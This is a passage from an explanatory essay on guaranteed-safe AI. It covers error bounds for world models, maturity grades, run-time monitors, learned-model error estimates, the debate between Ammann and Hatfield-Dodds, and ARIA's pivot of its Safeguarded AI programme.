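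1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ kε

If the model gives the pump a 0.2 percent chance of overheating in the next 100 minutes and the error rate ε is 0.0001, the true chance could be as high as 1.2 percent. Most of that figure is an allowance for model error, so a better controller would hardly lower it. The bound is tight, meaning that the gap is this large for some systems, and *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) repeats this conclusion. The bound approaches 1 as the time horizon k grows, so the model cannot support a guarantee for unlimited time unless its error rate is zero.

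The condition has to hold for every pair of corresponding states and, when a policy chooses the actions, for every action. Bian and Abate show that under a looser version of the definition, which other researchers had used, the error in the probability of reaching a given state can grow to 1 in two steps, however small ε is. Test scores are averages, so they fall well short of showing that the condition holds. The pump network's average error was near 1 degree, but it was off by 30 degrees for a nearly dry pump in hot weather.

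### The same grades and a different error rate

Suppose two firms each build a world model of the same pumps. Both document their data, test their code, train several networks and have colleagues review the results. Each then counts how often the measured temperature fell outside the predicted range in 10,000 independent predictions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Data representation | 2 | 2 |
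| Domain awareness | 1 | 1 |
| Code verification | 2 | 2 |
| Solution verification | 1 | 1 |
| Validation | 2 | 2 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 2 | 2 |
| Outcomes outside the predicted range | 1 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |
| Safety over 100 steps, at least | 99% | 37% |

The last row treats the measured rates as the true ones. With 95 percent confidence, model A's error rate could be as high as 4.7 in 10,000, which would lower its guarantee to about 95 percent. Model B's ranges contain 99 percent of outcomes, which most assessors would consider very good. Both firms did the same work to measure these rates, and the profiles are identical because PCMM deliberately leaves accuracy out of its grades.

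A third firm might skip the external review and repeated training, get lower grades, and still have the most accurate model, but people outside the firm would have little reason to believe its error count.

### The gap between the model and the world

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI have concentrated on this gap. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people work directly on what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

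*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers these objections and quotes the critic Andrew Dickson. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars with formally verified software on board. The verification guaranteed the program's internal correctness but not the landing, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. AI has since made proofs about software much easier, as the 123 verified libraries show, but those proofs don't make a model of Mars more accurate.

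Ammann's main reply is that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A sound overapproximation allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. For every state s and action a,

Real(s, a) ⊆ Model(s, a)

where each side is the set of possible next states. Suppose real pumps warm by at most 2 degrees a minute. A model that allows up to 3 is inexact but sound. Then ε is zero, and a proof relative to the model holds for the real pump over any horizon. A model that allows only 1 degree is unsound, and a proof based on it may be worthless.

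This makes the controller more cautious. If opening the valve takes two minutes to have any effect, the verifier has to allow for 6 degrees of further warming instead of the real 4, so the controller must open the valve at 84 degrees instead of 86. If the developer had so little information that the model had to allow for warming of 20 degrees a minute, the valve would have to open at 50 degrees, and the pump might be hard to use.

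Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree most sharply over whether anyone could find a useful overapproximation in biology. Some proponents want DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that it would be enough to check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and to refuse the sequence if so, without predicting the whole course of an infection. Because this check overapproximates the danger, it would also block some useful gene therapies. The check would also need reliable predictions of how proteins bind, and toxins that do harm without a virus would need a separate check.

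Ammann also argues that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed-safe AI at least states them openly. This advantage holds when engineers write the model, but it mostly disappears with a level 1 model, whose assumptions nobody can read.

### Run-time monitors and short horizons

Ammann and the 2024 proposal both add a run-time monitor, software that compares what the system does with what the world model predicted. If the two diverge, a simpler and more conservative backup controller takes over. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in a simulator that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat. Nobody has proved how accurately the springs represent the rubber, but a monitor could detect when the ball stops behaving as the simulator predicts.

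A monitor greatly reduces the evidence a guarantee needs. If it misses a share m of the model's errors, or catches them too late, the chance of an uncaught error is at most ε × m per step. The pump company could show that ε is at most 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 error-free trials. It could then deliberately cause 3,000 departures from the model, for example by blocking a pipe, and show that the monitor caught every one in time. Together these results support an uncaught error rate of one in a million from about 6,000 trials instead of three million. (Each result has 95 percent confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90 percent.)

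The calculation assumes that the errors the company causes resemble the ones that will occur. A monitor also can't detect an error in the measurements it relies on, such as a thermometer that reads 3 degrees low. And the backup has to be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. Any proof that the backup will stop the car in time also depends on a world model, although it may need weaker assumptions.

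Critics also say guarantees will be possible only over short periods, and Ammann replies that short periods may be enough. In one design, a verifier lets the advanced controller act only if it can prove that a backup controller could still recover the system afterwards, and that proof may cover as few as two steps. Short proofs are easier to find, and each one starts from a fresh measurement, so prediction errors have less time to accumulate. But the risk still adds up over repeated use. If ε is 1 in 1,000 per step, a two-step proof guarantees safety with 99.8 percent probability, and 500 such proofs in a row guarantee it with 37 percent, the same as one proof covering 1,000 steps.

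According to Ammann, the approach works best where the science is solid and the dynamics are not chaotic, as in managing electricity grids or supply chains. Ammann considers it a poor choice for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people will do.

### Learned models with a measurable error

A level 1 model could support a guarantee if somebody could measure or bound its error. According to *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024), formal reasoning about a simplified, learned model gives guarantees only with a bound on the model's approximation error. Researchers have several ways to bound this error.

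The most direct approach is to widen the model's predictions until they contain the data. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) does this for a hydraulic brake unit. The researchers trained a small network to predict the next brake pressure from the last ten pressures and commands. Because its predictions were slightly off, they added bounded uncertainty inside the network and at its output, and enlarged the bounds until every measured pressure lay within the predicted range. The brakes may still leave that range under conditions nobody measured. If past and future measurements are exchangeable, a range widened by a single factor until it just contains N measurements will miss the next one with probability about 1/(N + 1), by the ranking argument behind conformal intervals. Reaching an error rate of one in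 a million would therefore take about a million measurements.

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, want a guarantee that also holds between the measurements. They compress the system's state to a few numbers, learn how those numbers change with a Gaussian process, and divide the compressed space into cells. For each cell they list every cell the system might reach next. If every possible path reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe cells, the real system will do so too. They demonstrated the method on several systems, including one with 26 dimensions and a neural network in control. The error of the learned dynamics at a point x satisfies

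error ≤ σ(x) × √(B² − d)

where σ(x) is the Gaussian process's standard deviation, d comes from the data, and B limits, roughly, how large and how sharply varying the unknown function can be. The data cannot supply B. A function with a narrow spike between two measurements fits them just as well as a smooth one but requires a much larger B. If σ is 0.5, d is 0 and the researchers set B to 2, the margin is 1. If the real system needs a B of 6, the margin should have been 3, and the proof is invalid. So an assessor would have to ask for a physical reason to believe the value of B.

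Other methods assume that the gap is negligible in part of the state space. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) defines a "certain set" of states and actions and assumes that the model's bias is negligible there. That may well be true near plentiful data, but it is worth checking because the ensembles for Hurricane Lee agreed on wrong forecasts.

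Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, measure the error statistically. They train a small model with a finite number of states, which existing software can verify, together with a policy that acts on those states. For safety properties, the average difference between the real system and the small model is at most

γL / (1 − γ)

where L is the small model's average error in predicting the next state, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, a discounted probability can be off by about 0.1 on average. The developer can estimate L from samples with stated confidence, which is a big improvement on an assumption. But it is an average over the states the policy visits. For two real states that share one simplified state, the bound is divided by how often the policy visits each of them. If it visits each in 0.1 percent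 of steps, the bound becomes about 200, which is useless for a probability.

A bound on a world model's error under one policy doesn't automatically hold under another. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true reward is negative. The model's overall prediction error stays small because the policy that gathered the data almost never entered that region, but a planner that trusts the model would go there. The paper proves that the gap between the model and reality stays bounded if the new policy is close enough to the old one, meaning that no action becomes more likely by a factor of 1/γ or more. With γ = 0.99, an action the old policy chose 10 percent of the time could rise to only about 10.1 percent. A developer can improve a policy through many such small steps, with fresh data each time, but the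 theorem doesn't cover a planner that picks the best of thousands of options.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) acknowledges that current estimates of this kind of error are conservative and often static. In one example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut that the model predicts to be safe, although forklifts use it. Delgrange proposes certificates that software would update as the robot collects data, so that the verifier would treat the shortcut as uncertified until there was evidence about it. The proposal is a research agenda, and no working system exists yet.

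### ARIA's change of course

The largest public test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

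In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. The programme would instead broaden its verification tools, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

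ARIA later also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into the tools. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each "blue team" in the cybersecurity call.

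ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it is not evidence that world models of physical systems are impossible. It does move the programme towards problems where the world model is easier to justify. Unlike a river or an epidemic, a firewall runs on processors and network protocols that people designed to written rules. Ammann still wants to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models such as those of climate or disease, the thesis suggests that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency.

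The thesis also predicts that trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and it recommends that people focus their audits there. A world model of a physical system is largely a collection of such assumptions. The programme ends in 2027, so it will probably produce less evidence about certifying these assumptions than ARIA first planned.

### Certificate, precondition or record

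A certificate for a world model would have to state a claim that a third party could use in the safety calculation. For the pump, the certificate might read, "With these weights, for loads up to 100 percent and air temperatures up to 45 degrees, and for any valve setting, the temperature leaves the predicted range in at most 1 of every 10,000 minutes, with 95 percent confidence." A maturity profile contains neither the error rate nor the range of conditions and actions. Model B above could have level 3 in every row and still be unfit for a 1,000-step guarantee.

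The best argument for using a profile as a certificate comes from aviation. Regulators can't measure extremely rare software failures before an aircraft flies, so they accept a list of completed objectives. A profile could work the same way if models with high grades failed less often. Aviation can check its objectives against decades of flights, but nobody appears to have compared the grades of learned world models with their later errors, so there is not yet a basis for converting a grade into an error rate.

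A profile is more useful as a precondition for relying on a proof. An error rate is only as reliable as the trials used to estimate it, and several elements of the profile cover problems that could invalidate those trials. The entries below are judgements about a model with fixed weights.

| Element | What can go wrong with the proof if the evidence is weak | Require a minimum grade? |
|---|---|---|
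| Data | The trials come from conditions that the controller won't meet | Yes |
| Domain awareness | Nothing supports the error rate outside the tested conditions | Only if the guarantee extends beyond them |
| Code verification | The verifier analyses a different function from the one that runs | Yes |
| Solution verification | Little, because the trials measure this network's error whatever its training was like | No |
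| Validation | Nobody knows the error rate | Yes, with the rate stated |
| Uncertainty quantification | The predicted ranges leave out things the system can do | Yes |

Requiring a high grade in every row would reject some sound guarantees. A network from a single training run can be a good basis for a proof if it has been tested in enough independent trials. A hand-written model with a proof of soundness might have almost no training data to grade. The minimum grades should also be open to challenge, since a good monitor can make up for weak validation. Like the error rate, they no longer apply once the weights change.

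The profile records effort, as its designers intended, and that record affects how much anyone should believe the error rate. The best of many versions can pass a test by luck, even a test that requires error-free trials. If a firm trains 20 world models with true error rates just above one in a million, and their results are independent, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one completes three million trials without an error. A reviewer who knows about the other 19 would ask for three million new trials.
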